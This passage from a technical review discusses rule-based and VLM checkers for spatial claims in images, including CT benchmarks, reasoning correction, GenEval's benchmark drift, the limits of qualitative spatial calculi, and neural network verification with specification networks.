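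The agent's rule uses the centre of an organ's box, while the answer key's rule uses the organ's centre of mass, so even a perfect box could give a different relation from the key. For example, if an L-shaped organ has an upright bar 10 pixels wide and 60 high, and a foot 50 pixels wide and 10 high, the centre of its box is 30 pixels from the left edge, but its centre of mass is only 19. Wolf and colleagues used only organs at least 50 pixels apart, which removes many borderline cases. If they measured that distance in a straight line, though, two organs could be far apart vertically but have nearly the same horizontal position, and a left-right question about them would still depend on a few pixels.

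In the benchmark, "left" means the left side of the image, whereas radiologists usually mean the patient's left, which appears on the right in a standard CT view. Wolf and colleagues rotated and flipped the slices at random so that models couldn't answer from knowledge of anatomy. To check a real report, the agent would need to know how the slice is oriented.

The random flips help explain why VLMs do so badly on their own. On left-right questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time and normal anatomy 75.7% of the time, so it was mostly relying on learned anatomy. When Wolf and colleagues put letters on the organs and asked only about the letters, its accuracy exceeded 85%. The letters showed where the organs were, but GPT-4o still had to compare their positions. So much of the agent's 42-point gain over direct questioning probably comes from locating the organs and ignoring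 their names, and less from replacing the VLM's comparison with a rule.

An accuracy of 94% may also be too low for checking reports that are mostly right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 spatial statements in a set of reports are wrong, and the agent is equally accurate on right and wrong statements. It would dispute about 19 of the wrong statements and 59 of the right ones, so only about a quarter of the disputed statements would be wrong.

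### Checking a VLM's written reasoning

A VLM that reasons in steps may make several spatial claims before it answers. SymboUQ tests such claims against a written description that it assumes to be true. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests them against the image.

A VLM first extracts the claims and records the step in which each one appears. A claim can be about whether an object exists, where it is in the image, how it relates to another object in the picture, or which of two objects is nearer. "The cup is to the right of the plate and in front of it" becomes two claims. A detector that accepts text descriptions then finds the objects, and two other networks supply masks and depths. For left and right, the program compares box centres, with a margin for objects that are nearly aligned.

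The program also estimates how far it can trust the evidence about each object:

R_E = 2 |p − 0.5|

R_L = min(σ(s1), σ(s1 − s2))

g = R_E^α × R_L^β × R_M^γ, with α + β + γ = 1.

Here p is the estimated probability that the object is present, s1 and s2 are the detector's scores for its best and second-best locations, and σ is the S-shaped function used for soft predicates. R_M measures how stable the depth estimate is, and is 1 for claims that don't involve depth. If an object is reliably absent, the program marks any relation that mentions it as contradicted. If both objects are reliably present and each has a g of at least 0.75, the program decides whether the relation holds. Otherwise the verdict is *inconclusive*.

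Whether this safeguard catches an ambiguous claim can depend on the weights. Suppose a claim mentions "the cup" and the shelf holds two identical cups with equal, positive scores. Then R_L is 0.5, because the detector's scores do not distinguish between the cups. If p is 0.95, R_E is 0.9. With three equal weights, g is 0.77, so the program would proceed and might test the claim on the wrong cup. If R_L had half the weight and the other two a quarter each, g would be 0.69 and the verdict would be inconclusive.

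When reliable evidence contradicts at least one claim, the program reports the earliest such claim to the VLM, which rewrites its reasoning from that step onwards. Starting with the earliest error makes sense because later steps often build on earlier ones. If the evidence contradicts no claim, the original answer stands.

Yang and colleagues first examined how false claims relate to wrong answers. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, InternVL3.5-8B answered only 51.1% of questions correctly even when the image supported all its spatial claims, and 34.4% when the image contradicted at least one. Difficult photographs may cause both false claims and wrong answers, so the difference does not prove that correcting a claim would correct the answer.

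The main experiment is better evidence on that point. It covered three open VLMs with 8 to 11 billion parameters and five benchmarks, and the correction method came first in 11 of the 15 combinations. Average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, from 56.1% to 68.6% for InternVL3.5, and from 63.6% to 67.7% for Llama 3.2. It lost in four cases:

| Model and benchmark | With correction | Best competing method |
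| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL on GQA | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.2 on GQA | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.2 on POPE | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.2 on MMHal-Bench | 55.2% | 63.5% |

The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although GQA has 12,578 questions and LLaVA-Bench has 60. Qwen3-VL's 8-point gain on LLaVA-Bench amounts to five more right answers. On GQA, the method added 1 point to Qwen3-VL's score, 3 to Llama's and 17 to InternVL's, so its value depends heavily on the model. POPE tests only whether models can tell if objects are present, so gains there are weak evidence that the method improves answers about spatial relations.

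Yang and colleagues also had people label 291 extracted claims. The program's verdict matched the human label 94.9% of the time, but most of the claims were true, and only a "contradicted" verdict triggers a correction. For that verdict, the F1 score was 58.8% on both benchmarks. The published rates imply that the program correctly identified 10 contradicted claims in total and made 14 mistakes in which it missed a contradicted claim or wrongly reported one. SymboUQ's "contradicted" verdicts were also its least reliable. An auditor should look at the image before acting on a "contradicted" verdict.

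The inconclusive verdict seems to help. Removing the reliability test and letting all evidence count lowered accuracy on RealWorldQA by 3.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model.

### A fixed checker and better image generators

Image generators provide a longer record of how a rule-based checker performs over time. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) gave generators 553 short prompts, such as a request for one object to the left of another, and checked the images with a detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs with 80 kinds of object. To check position, the program compared the centres of the boxes the detector drew around the objects and required a minimum distance between them. Other prompts tested counts, colours and whether the objects were present. The checker agreed with human judges on 83% of images, while two judges agreed with each other on 88%.

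Two years later, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements on images from eight generators. The table shows six of these generators, with scores for all kinds of prompt combined. The last column shows the calculated score the checker would report if it always misjudged 17% of both correct and incorrect images, as its original agreement rate roughly suggests.

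| Generator | Human score | GenEval score | Expected with 17% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 78 |

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to newer images looking different from those the checker was built for. The last column suggests that a constant error rate would produce most of the gap. When about half the images were wrong, the checker wrongly passed about as many images as it wrongly failed, so the errors cancelled out. Now that few images are wrong, there are few wrongful passes to offset the wrongful failures. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why the checker ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and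 Bagel when people ranked it first.

When a correct image fails the check, the detector seems to be at fault more often than the geometric rule. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a system that generates and corrects images, reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the system's images that GenEval had failed. It judged 190 of them correct, including 32 of the 36 that tested position. In both position examples shown in the paper, GenEval had failed to find an object, a toothbrush in one and a baseball bat in the other. The position rule can also be wrong. Kamath and colleagues point out that it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because their bounding boxes overlap so much.

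GenEval 2, which replaces GenEval, uses a VLM to answer a separate question about each object, property and relation in the prompt, then averages the probabilities the VLM assigns to the correct answers. This predicted human judgements slightly better than asking one question about the whole prompt, with an AUROC of 94.5% against 92.4%. It also remained more reliable on generators released after the VLM. Its absolute scores can still differ substantially from human ratings. It estimated that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fully satisfied 44.6% of prompts, while people put the figure at 31.0%. It also no longer provides bounding boxes, so an auditor can't recompute a verdict about position.

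*EPIC* compares rule-based checking with VLM checking inside the same system. With detectors and geometric rules, the system scored 71.5% on GenEval 2's whole-prompt measure. With a VLM judging every requirement instead, it scored 63.7%. Most of this difference came from counting, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.0%. Accuracy on position fell only from 81.1% to 79.8%, so for these simple relations the rules were barely better than the VLM.

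### Current VLMs on simple spatial questions

The VLMs in the CT and reasoning experiments are small or, like GPT-4o, date from 2024. Larger and newer models do much better on ordinary relations. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports results on 500 questions about 20 scenes:

| Type of question | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative position | 77% | 90% | 93% |
| Height | 88% | 95% | 98% |
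| Depth | 70% | 93% | 92% |
| Distance | 18% | 18% | 27% |

Each type has only about 83 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But scores on distance were clearly low, with no model in the comparison exceeding 34%. A program with reliable coordinates would help most with distance questions. For simple relative position, a checker that is right 94% of the time may be no more accurate than the model it checks. Neither Abel and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues ran a leading 2026 model on the CT questions, so the agent's lead over such a model could be much smaller than 42 points.

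Vision models are less accurate when the picture is misleading. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered scenes of coloured blocks and balanced the questions so that a shortcut based on the flat picture gives the wrong answer to exactly half of them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 76% and 86%. On the medium set, GPT-5.5 answered 96% of questions correctly when the shortcut gave the right answer and 61% when it did not. All three models scored 99% to 100% when given each object's position on the ground and a numerical definition of each relation, so they could work out the relations but had trouble recovering the layout from the picture. These tests used low reasoning effort. At high effort, the models relied less on the shortcut, but it still affected their answers.

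Results on screenshots are similar. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested whether models could point to an element described by its position relative to another. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on left-right descriptions, succeeded 51% of the time. Across six hard types of description, including left-right and above-below, 60% to 92% of the models' answers pointed outside both candidate elements. When a model pointed to one of the two on a left-right or above-below question, it chose the correct one about 90% of the time.

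Reconstructing structure that the image does not show directly is harder still. In *StateSight* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 59%, 33% and 28% on three tasks of this kind, 21 to 36 points below people.

### Errors that the checker and the model share

A checker and a model can make the same mistake, as the camera and the LiDAR did with the simulated deer. In one of Dan's scenes, the question is whether a cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube is closer to the camera, so it looks wider than the gap, at 132 pixels to the gap's 60. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it fits. All three VLMs answered no. A rule that compares widths in pixels would give the same wrong answer, even if the detector had drawn every box perfectly.

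Dan also measured how well a program could answer from numbers alone. It received either exact pixel measurements or those measurements plus each object's distance from the camera:

| Relation | Pixel measurements | With camera distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is closer than B | 100% | 100% |
| A is taller than B | 50% | 69% |
| A touches B | 62% | 96% |
| A is between B and C | 94% | 100% |
| A fits between B and C | 65% | 97% |

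These scenes are deliberately misleading. When Dan placed objects at random, the shortcuts for the last four relations agreed with the truth on 82% to 99% of statements. A pixel-based checker could therefore look reliable in a test on ordinary photographs, even though it would fail on the same scenes as the VLM. Using depth data from a laser scanner or another source removes most of these shared failures.

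Shared errors also inflate agreement, as with the calibrated tumour rule. Suppose a model and a checker each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims wrong:

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that both get wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Model errors that the checker reports | 90 | 50 |
| Claims on which they agree | 820 | 900 |
| Share of those claims that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

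In the second case, the model and the checker agree more often, but the checker finds far fewer of the model's errors. The checker's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal this difference. To measure it, the auditor has to label some images by hand and count how often the checker is wrong on the ones the model got wrong. In this example, the checker would be wrong on 10% of those images with independent errors and 50% with shared errors.

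The same concern applies when a VLM does the checking. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the written reasoning of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, with scene graphs made by people. It marked the reasoning behind 39% of its own correct answers as poorly supported, though this partly reflects brevity, since the marking scheme also gives low scores to reasoning that just restates the question. To test for bias, Sousa and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-5.6, which was stricter but ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.88).

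*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) takes a similar precaution with image generators by reporting scores from both a Qwen and an InternVL judge. A second judge from another developer can expose a bias toward one family of models. But both judges may make the same error when the image itself is misleading, such as counting a cup's reflection as another cup. Paired questions and the model's internal activations provide evidence that does not depend on a second detector or judge.

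## Which spatial facts can the relations not express?

Even with perfect boxes, a checker will miss an error if its relations cannot express the fact that is wrong. In the earlier shelf example, every pairwise relation stays the same when the detector puts cup B's centre at 15 instead of 20. No rule that combines these relations can detect the change, and the proof is short.

### Why the rectangle algebra cannot define even spacing

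Suppose someone has written a formula E that is true exactly when three cups are evenly spaced. E may use any of the 169 rectangle relations, along with "and", "or", "not" and "there is a box such that", as often as its author likes. Now stretch the horizontal axis with this function:

| Position x | New position f(x) |
| --- | --- |
| up to 12 | x |
| 12 to 18 | 12 + (x − 12)/6 |
| 18 to 22 | x − 5 |
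| 22 to 28 | 17 + 11(x − 22)/6 |
| 28 and above | x |

This moves cup B's box from 18–22 to 13–17 and leaves A and C where they were. Because f always increases, edges keep their order, and edges that coincide still coincide. Allen's relations depend only on the order of edges, so every relation between the cups stays the same.

E may also refer to other boxes. If some box D made a "there is a box such that" statement true before the stretch, the stretched version of D makes it true afterwards. The inverse of f also always increases, so the same argument works in reverse. E therefore has the same truth value before and after the stretch. But the distances between the centres were 10 and 10 before, and are 5 and 15 afterwards, so E is wrong in one of the two cases.

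Allowing a tolerance in the definition doesn't help, because a stronger stretch can make the row as uneven as one likes.

The proof works because the algebra describes only the order of the edges. *Complexity Classification Transfer for CSPs via Algebraic Products* (Bodirsky, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) also shows that "meets" alone is enough to recover that order. A's left edge is to the left of B's exactly when there are intervals U and V such that U meets A, U meets V, and V meets B, because V then runs from A's left edge to B's. Allen's relations therefore capture the complete order of the edges but no distances.

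The same argument rules out any statement about lengths or their ratios, such as "twice as far" or, for two separate cups, "wider than". Since each axis can stretch independently, the rectangle algebra also can't express the difference between a square and a long strip, or the fact that three cups stand on a slanted line. If the cups' centres are at (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30), a horizontal stretch can move the middle one to (15, 20) without changing any relation.

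RCC-8 can express even less about position. Renz and Nebel (1998), in *On the Complexity of Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, define its eight relations by whether two regions or their interiors share points and whether one lies within the other. None of this changes if the picture is stretched and bent like a rubber sheet, without tearing or gluing. Such a deformation can move cup A around the other two to the far end of the row, so RCC-8 describes three separate cups the same way whatever their order, and cannot express "left of" or "between".

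RCC-8 cannot express how many dimensions a space has. Renz and Nebel note that if a set of RCC-8 constraints has a solution in a space of some dimension, it has one in every dimension, provided that regions may consist of several pieces. For example, three one-piece intervals on a line cannot all touch one another without overlapping, but three regions can if one of them has two pieces and the other two lie side by side between those pieces. *Topological Logics with Connectedness over Euclidean Spaces* (2011) takes the fact that dimension makes no difference as a sign of RCC-8's "restricted expressive power".

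### Putting measurement back

Some calculi do compare lengths. The survey by Dylla and colleagues includes INDU (interval and duration network), which adds to Allen's relations whether the first interval is shorter than, as long as, or longer than the second. Seven of Allen's thirteen relations already determine this. For example, an interval that lies during another must be shorter. The other six each split into three, giving 7 + 18 = 25 relations.

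INDU can express even spacing if the layer treats the empty spaces between the cups as intervals. The space between A and B runs from 12 to 18 and the one between B and C from 22 to 28, so both are 6 pixels long. If B instead runs from 13 to 17, the spaces run from 12 to 13 and from 17 to 28, and INDU records that the left one is shorter. But it would also record "shorter" for spaces of 5.9 and 6 pixels. Measured positions always contain some noise, so a rule that requires exact equality would reject almost every row.

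A usable rule therefore needs a tolerance, which is a measurement. If two gaps count as equal when they differ by at most 3 pixels, a program needs coordinates to test the rule.

The tolerance also makes "equal" non-transitive for gaps, as it did for the heights of the cups' tops. In a row of eleven cups, each gap can be 3 pixels wider than the one before. Any three neighbouring cups then pass the rule, even though the gaps grow from 6 pixels to 33. To catch this, the rule has to compare the largest gap in the row with the smallest.

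*Qualitative spatial reasoning* (Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings, 1991) describes the same problem with gears. Two gears can mesh even if their teeth differ slightly in size, because there is some play between them. In a long enough series of gears, each with slightly larger teeth than the last, every gear meshes with its neighbours, but the first and last gears would not mesh with each other.

This makes composition useless for a reasoning program. If gap 1 equals gap 2 and gap 2 equals gap 3, gaps 1 and 3 may or may not be equal. A program that works with numbers can still conclude that they differ by at most 6 pixels.

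### What a box hides

Reducing objects to boxes discards information before the program computes any relation. Take an L-shaped object 10 units wide and 10 high, with one arm up the left side and the other along the bottom. Each arm is 2 units thick, so the L fills only 36 of the 100 square units in its box. A square occupies 5 to 7 on both axes. Its box lies strictly inside the L's box, so its rectangle relation to the L is (during, during), and RCC-8 applied to the boxes gives "non-tangential proper part". But the square is actually outside the L, 3 units from its nearest part.

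Cohn and Renz warn that one region can appear to contain another when it doesn't, because its projections on both axes contain the other's. They consider bounding boxes safe for objects that are rectangles aligned with the axes, such as blocks of text on an envelope. Even rotating a rectangle can cause errors, since a plank 10 units long and 2 wide, tilted by 45 degrees, fills only 28% of its upright box.

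These errors are one-sided, which an auditor can use. A correct box contains the whole object, so if two boxes are apart, the objects are too. A rule *against* contact may raise false alarms, as with the leaning planks, but it won't miss a contact. A rule that *requires* contact or containment, such as "the cup must be in the tray", is more dangerous because it can pass when the cup is outside. If the auditor knows only that the square's box lies strictly inside the L's, five of the eight RCC-8 relations between the objects are still possible.

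The masks yield the correct relation, "disconnected", but they would yield the same relation if the square were on the other side of the room. The layer needs the L's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around it, to express that the square sits in the corner of the L. The hull's slanted edge cuts the square exactly in half, so the square is inside the box, half inside the hull, and outside the object. Everyday language often relies on the hull, as when we say a spoon is "in" a cup even though it is not part of the cup's material. Cohn and Renz point out that "in" has many other meanings, so someone has to choose one before writing a rule.

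### Contact and support in three dimensions

An image also removes depth. Suppose a cup 8 centimetres wide stands 1 metre from a camera and appears 80 pixels wide, from −40 to 40 measured horizontally from the image centre. An identical cup stands 2 metres from the camera, with its centre 10 centimetres to the right, and appears from 30 to 70. The outlines overlap by 10 pixels, although the second cup is a metre farther from the camera.

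The reverse inference is safer. If the full outlines of two objects are apart in the image, the objects do not touch, because objects that touch in space share at least one point in the image. However, most masks cover only the visible part of an object, so the masks of two touching objects may be apart if a third object hides the point of contact. In Dan's misleading block scenes, adding each object's distance from the camera made a program much better at judging contact.

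Occlusion calculi treat hiding as its own relation instead of recording it as overlap. Dylla and colleagues list several, including one with 20 relations. These calculi better match what a camera records, but an object that hides another may or may not be touching it, so checking a rule about contact still requires depth information.

Even exact positions in three dimensions don't determine whether a cup is "on" a shelf, because "on" usually involves support. Suppose a cup runs from 16 to 20 and the shelf beneath it ends at 19. The cup's centre of mass, at 18, is above the shelf, so the cup stays in place. If the shelf ended at 17, the cup would tip off unless something else held it. The relation is the same in both cases, because the shelf overlaps the cup horizontally and meets it vertically. This also follows from the invariance proof, since the cup's stability depends on a distance.

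An object's position also doesn't always show what is supporting it. A cup resting lightly on a shelf while a hand holds it has the same position as one the shelf supports. The geometric check that Wu and Yu used for their robot requires one object to be higher than the other and nearly centred over it, which is also true of a cup hanging on a thread above a block. A robot could find out what supports the cup by pushing the block away and watching the cup, but a program with only a single image can only estimate the answer.

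### Whose left?

Whether one object is left of another often depends on a third thing, the point of view. Dylla and colleagues give the example of a hiker who describes a mountain peak as left of a lake. Someone on the opposite shore would say it is to the right. A complete predicate would therefore be left-of(peak, lake, hiker). They give this as a main reason for using calculi with three-place relations.

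"Left" can be judged from the viewer's point of view, from an object's, or from one set by convention. Only an object with a front, such as a car, has its own left, so "the cup's left" has no meaning for a plain round cup. Radiology uses the patient's left by convention. The liver is on the right side of the body, so a standard CT view shows it on the left side of the image. "The liver is left of the spleen" is therefore true of the image but false of the patient.

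A checker that ignores the frame can find contradictions where there are none. If three people, A, B and C, sit around a round table facing its centre, it can be true that B is on A's left, C is on B's left, and A is on C's left. But if the layer treats these relations as positions along a line, they form the same kind of cycle as the impossible claims about the three cups, and Bellman-Ford will reject them. The layer should store the frame with each relation and compose only relations that share a frame.

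*AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) reports that VLMs also often answer inconsistently when a question does not say whose viewpoint applies, and attributes this to a lack of training on reference frames and object orientations. It addresses this with a training set that ties each answer to a specific viewpoint. Stating the viewpoint does not fully solve the problem, since the strong VLM that Kamali and colleagues tested did much worse from an object's viewpoint than from the camera's.

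Models can answer some questions about viewpoint well. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), seven models scored between 91% and 100% on questions such as whether an object was close to them as the speaker. Closeness requires only the speaker's position, while "left" also requires the direction the speaker is facing, which may explain part of the difference in difficulty.

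### Words that apply by degrees

Even when the frame of reference is clear, people do not treat "above" as simply true or false. Rules based on coordinates matched the yes-or-no answers that Khemlani and colleagues collected, but the questions were about small circles, which hide the effects of shape and size.

Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception*, asked people to rate how well sentences with words such as "above" described simple pictures. Ratings fell as the upper object moved sideways. Predicting the ratings required both the direction from the nearest part of the lower object and the direction from its centre of mass.

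Their model draws an arrow from every point of the lower object to the upper one. An arrow gets less weight the further it starts from the spot most directly below the upper object. The model then adds up the weighted arrows, and the predicted rating falls as the sum tilts away from vertical. A separate factor lowers the rating if the upper object drops below the top of the lower one.

For example, a ball might hang 5 units above the left end of a long plank. To keep the sum short, take only three points of the plank, at 0, 15 and 30 units to the right of the spot below the ball, with weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.04:

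| Method | Tilt from vertical |
| --- | --- |
| Nearest point only | 0° |
| Weighted sum of the three arrows | 34° |
| Middle of the three points only | 72° |

A rule based on the nearest point treats the ball as perfectly above the plank, while one based on centres treats it as mostly to the left. The weighted sum falls between the two, as people's ratings do.

A soft predicate, such as the ones in SATURN, also gives a graded score. But the programmer sets its margin and temperature, so a left-of score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of people would accept "left of". To make the score match human usage, someone has to collect ratings and fit the formula to them. People are also likely to disagree about borderline cases, where a "wrong" relation may be just a different use of the word.

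### What richer relations cost

Adding relations to the language can also make reasoning harder. The basic problem is *satisfiability*, which means deciding whether any arrangement of objects makes every claim in a list true. If a claim can allow several relations, this problem is NP-complete for RCC-8, so a proposed arrangement is easy to check, but every known method of solving the problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

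Renz and Nebel proved that the problem is this hard by translating a logic puzzle into regions. The puzzle has groups of three true-or-false values, and the values in a group must not all be equal. "True" means that one region lies inside another, and "false" means the reverse. If all three values were equal, three regions would each lie strictly inside the next in a loop. This is impossible, because each region would then lie strictly inside itself. Any fast method for RCC-8 would also solve the puzzle quickly.

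The problem becomes easy if the claims use only certain sets of relations. The eight basic relations of RCC-8 form 256 possible sets, including the empty set. Renz (1999) proved in *Maximal Tractable Fragments of the Region Connection Calculus* that exactly three maximal collections of these sets include all the basic relations and still allow a solution in polynomial time. *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (2011) gives the sizes of two of these collections as 160 and 158 sets.

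The rectangle algebra has 2^169 sets of basic relations, far too many for the computer searches that researchers had used for smaller calculi. In 1999, Balbiani and colleagues found a large collection of these sets for which path consistency detects every contradiction, but they could not tell whether it was maximal. Bodirsky and colleagues proved that it is the only maximal one containing all the basic relations. Adding any other set makes checking consistency NP-complete.

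Their result also shows which kinds of uncertainty are easy to reason about. A set belongs to the easy collection if a list of conditions on the edges can define it. Each condition may join any number of "not equal" comparisons with "or", but may contain at most one comparison of another kind, such as "less than". The set for an uncertain edge, {before, meets, overlaps}, is in the easy collection because it means that A begins before B begins and A ends before B ends. The set {before, after}, which means "the cups are apart, but in an unknown order", is outside it because it needs two "less than" comparisons joined by "or".

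With some additions, the problem is hard even when every claim gives a single relation:

| Language | What it can express | Difficulty when each claim gives one relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RCC-8 | contact and containment | cubic time |
| Rectangle algebra | order of box edges on two axes | cubic time |
| INDU | order and relative length of intervals | polynomial time |
| LR calculus | whether a point is left or right of the line through two others | NP-hard |
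| RCC-8 with "convex" | contact, containment and which regions have no dents | as hard as solving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers |

Convexity makes reasoning about regions computationally hard because convex regions can encode statements about which points lie on a common line. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits this result to a 1999 paper by Davis, Gotts and Cohn. *Realizing RCC8 networks using convex regions* (2014) shows that the problem is equally hard in any fixed number of dimensions from two upwards.

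The difficulty of reasoning about direction depends on the kind of direction. Compass directions between points are easy because they only require comparing coordinates on fixed axes. For directions between boxes, Sciavicco (2013), in *Spatial Reasoning with Rectangular Cardinal Relations*, describes an easy fragment and finds that the problem becomes NP-complete with the additional relations the paper examines. Directions relative to other objects, as in the LR calculus, are hard even without additional relations, and Dylla and colleagues list solving systems of polynomial equations as the general method for them.

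These results matter when the layer has claims but no coordinates, as with a VLM's separate answers. If the layer has coordinates, it doesn't need to search for an arrangement. For instance, it can test whether cup C is left of the line from A to B with one short formula. The results describe worst cases, and a scene with six objects is rarely hard for any method.

Adding measurements can take less computation than adding convexity. Bodirsky and colleagues point out that the easy part of the rectangle algebra fits into existing methods for metric constraints. Even spacing, where two gaps differ by at most 3 pixels, is two linear inequalities, so a program can add it to the easy relations and still finish in polynomial time. *A Tractable Formalism for Combining Rectangular Cardinal Relations with Metric Constraints* similarly combines the directions between boxes with limits on their width,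 height and distance apart.

### How many relations are enough?

Each gap in the language could be filled by adding a relation, but a longer list is harder to read. Dylla and colleagues list an extension of the rectangle algebra that has 729 relations instead of 169. In one family of direction calculi, the number of relations grows with the square of the angular resolution. At the extreme, a language could have a separate name for every whole-pixel displacement between two objects. In an image 1,000 pixels square, that would take about 4 million names, which would be harder for an auditor to use than the coordinates themselves.

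Forbus and colleagues argued that no compromise works for every task. Their example is a wheel with a bump rolling against a wheel with a notch. Whether they roll smoothly depends on the exact sizes of the bump, the notch and the wheels. If one wheel is larger than the other, a bump that fits the notch on the first turn will miss it on the next. Describing the notch as "small" in advance doesn't help, because a notch that is small for one bump may be large for another.

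To solve this, they kept the measurements and derived only the relations that each task needed. Their program, CLOCK, started from a drawing with exact dimensions, worked out which contacts between the parts mattered, and produced a qualitative simulation of a complete mechanical clock.

A symbolic layer can do the same, since it needs only the relations that its rules use. For the shelf, left-of, touching and evenly-spaced may be enough. The invariance proof shows that evenly-spaced cannot be built from the other two, but a programmer can still compute it directly from the centres. The rule stays short, and an auditor who doubts a verdict can look up the formula and its tolerance.

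This is a good answer for a layer with a fixed purpose, although a readable name can hide a lot of code. Forbus and colleagues make this complaint about a predicate called "mesh", which is almost no help in determining whether two new gears would fit together. The layer also tests only what its designers named. If no rule covers spacing, the layer won't flag an uneven row, and an auditor who asks about it later will need the coordinates. Similarly, Belmecheri and colleagues state that the first version of the Qualitative Explainable Graph contains no distances or speeds, so nobody could use the graph alone to find out how close a car came to a pedestrian.

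## Can a relation be proved to hold for all inputs?

Proving a rule such as "the car must brake for a stop sign" requires a definition of the set of all images that contain a stop sign, and nobody can write one down. The definition would have to be a formula over pixel values that covered every position, angle, size and state of wear of the sign. Such a formula could itself be used to detect stop signs, so a neural network wouldn't be needed.

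Standard verification avoids this problem by proving only *local robustness*, which means that the output stays the same for all near-copies of one photograph, such as images within 2 grey levels per pixel of the shelf photograph. A proof about stop signs in general needs a property that refers to stop signs.

### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use another neural network, which they call a *specification network*, to define the concept. This network, g, only determines whether an image contains a stop sign. The property of the driving network f is then that, for every image x, if g(x) is "yes", f(x) is "decelerate".

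A program can turn this property into a question for an existing solver:

1. It gives every neuron in both networks a variable for its output. The networks share their input variables because they receive the same image.
2. It adds the equations that compute each neuron. These networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. If a neuron's weighted sum is Y, its output X must be 0 when Y ≤ 0 and equal to Y when Y > 0.
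3. It adds the opposite of the property: g answers "yes" and f does not decelerate.
4. The solver, Marabou, searches for values that satisfy all of this. If none exist, the property is proved. If the solver finds some, the input variables give an image that breaks the property.

Suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1 that measures its redness. If g answers "yes" above 0.6 and f brakes above 0.7, the solver can return x = 0.65 as a counterexample, where g answers "yes" but f does not brake. If f instead brakes above 0.58, there is no counterexample and the property is proved.

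Suppose a faded stop sign has a redness of 0.57. Neither network reacts to it, so the car drives past a real sign without violating the proved property. Conversely, if g misclassifies a red balloon with a redness of 0.65 as a sign, a driving network that correctly ignores the balloon fails verification.

Even so, the proof limits how often f can fail, because f can miss a real sign only if g misses it too. If g misses 1 sign in 200, f misses at most 1 in 200. But measuring g's error rate takes labelled photographs, and an engineer could use the same photographs to test f directly. The proof therefore adds most when g has had much more testing than f, or when a company often retrains f. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply such reference networks. They also recommend training g and f on different data, which makes shared errors less likely.

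Their experiments used very small networks. For the first property on traffic signs, the images were 16 × 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and g had three of 5. Across ten kinds of sign and ten handwritten digits, the results were:

| Property | Traffic signs | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If g recognizes a class, f reports that class | proved every time | counterexamples, one timeout |
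| If the image resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| f and g compute nearly the same function | counterexamples | counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic signs made those proofs possible. But the property covers every possible image, including random noise, on which two separately trained networks would often disagree. The property would also hold trivially if g never output "yes". The paper doesn't report g's accuracy, so an auditor should first use the solver to find one image for which g outputs "yes".

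The second property uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to decide whether an image resembles the training data. The counterexamples for digits were often random noise without this condition, but Xie and colleagues found some that looked like digits when they included it. Those are more useful to an engineer.

A network that generates images can also define the set of inputs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which one network draws a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the drawing. Verifiers have to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The images depend on only five numbers, the distance and four that control the surroundings, so the set is easy to define. However, the proof covers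 only images that the generator can draw.

### Concepts read through CLIP

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) specifies properties that a classifier's learned features should have. For example, whenever the classifier outputs "truck", its features should indicate wheels more strongly than ears.

To measure how strongly the features indicate a concept, they use CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Mangal and colleagues average the vectors of many captions about wheels to get a direction q for that concept. They then fit a map z = Mw + d from the classifier's features w to CLIP's image vectors. "Wheels more than ears" becomes

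z · q_wheels / |q_wheels| > z · q_ears / |q_ears|.

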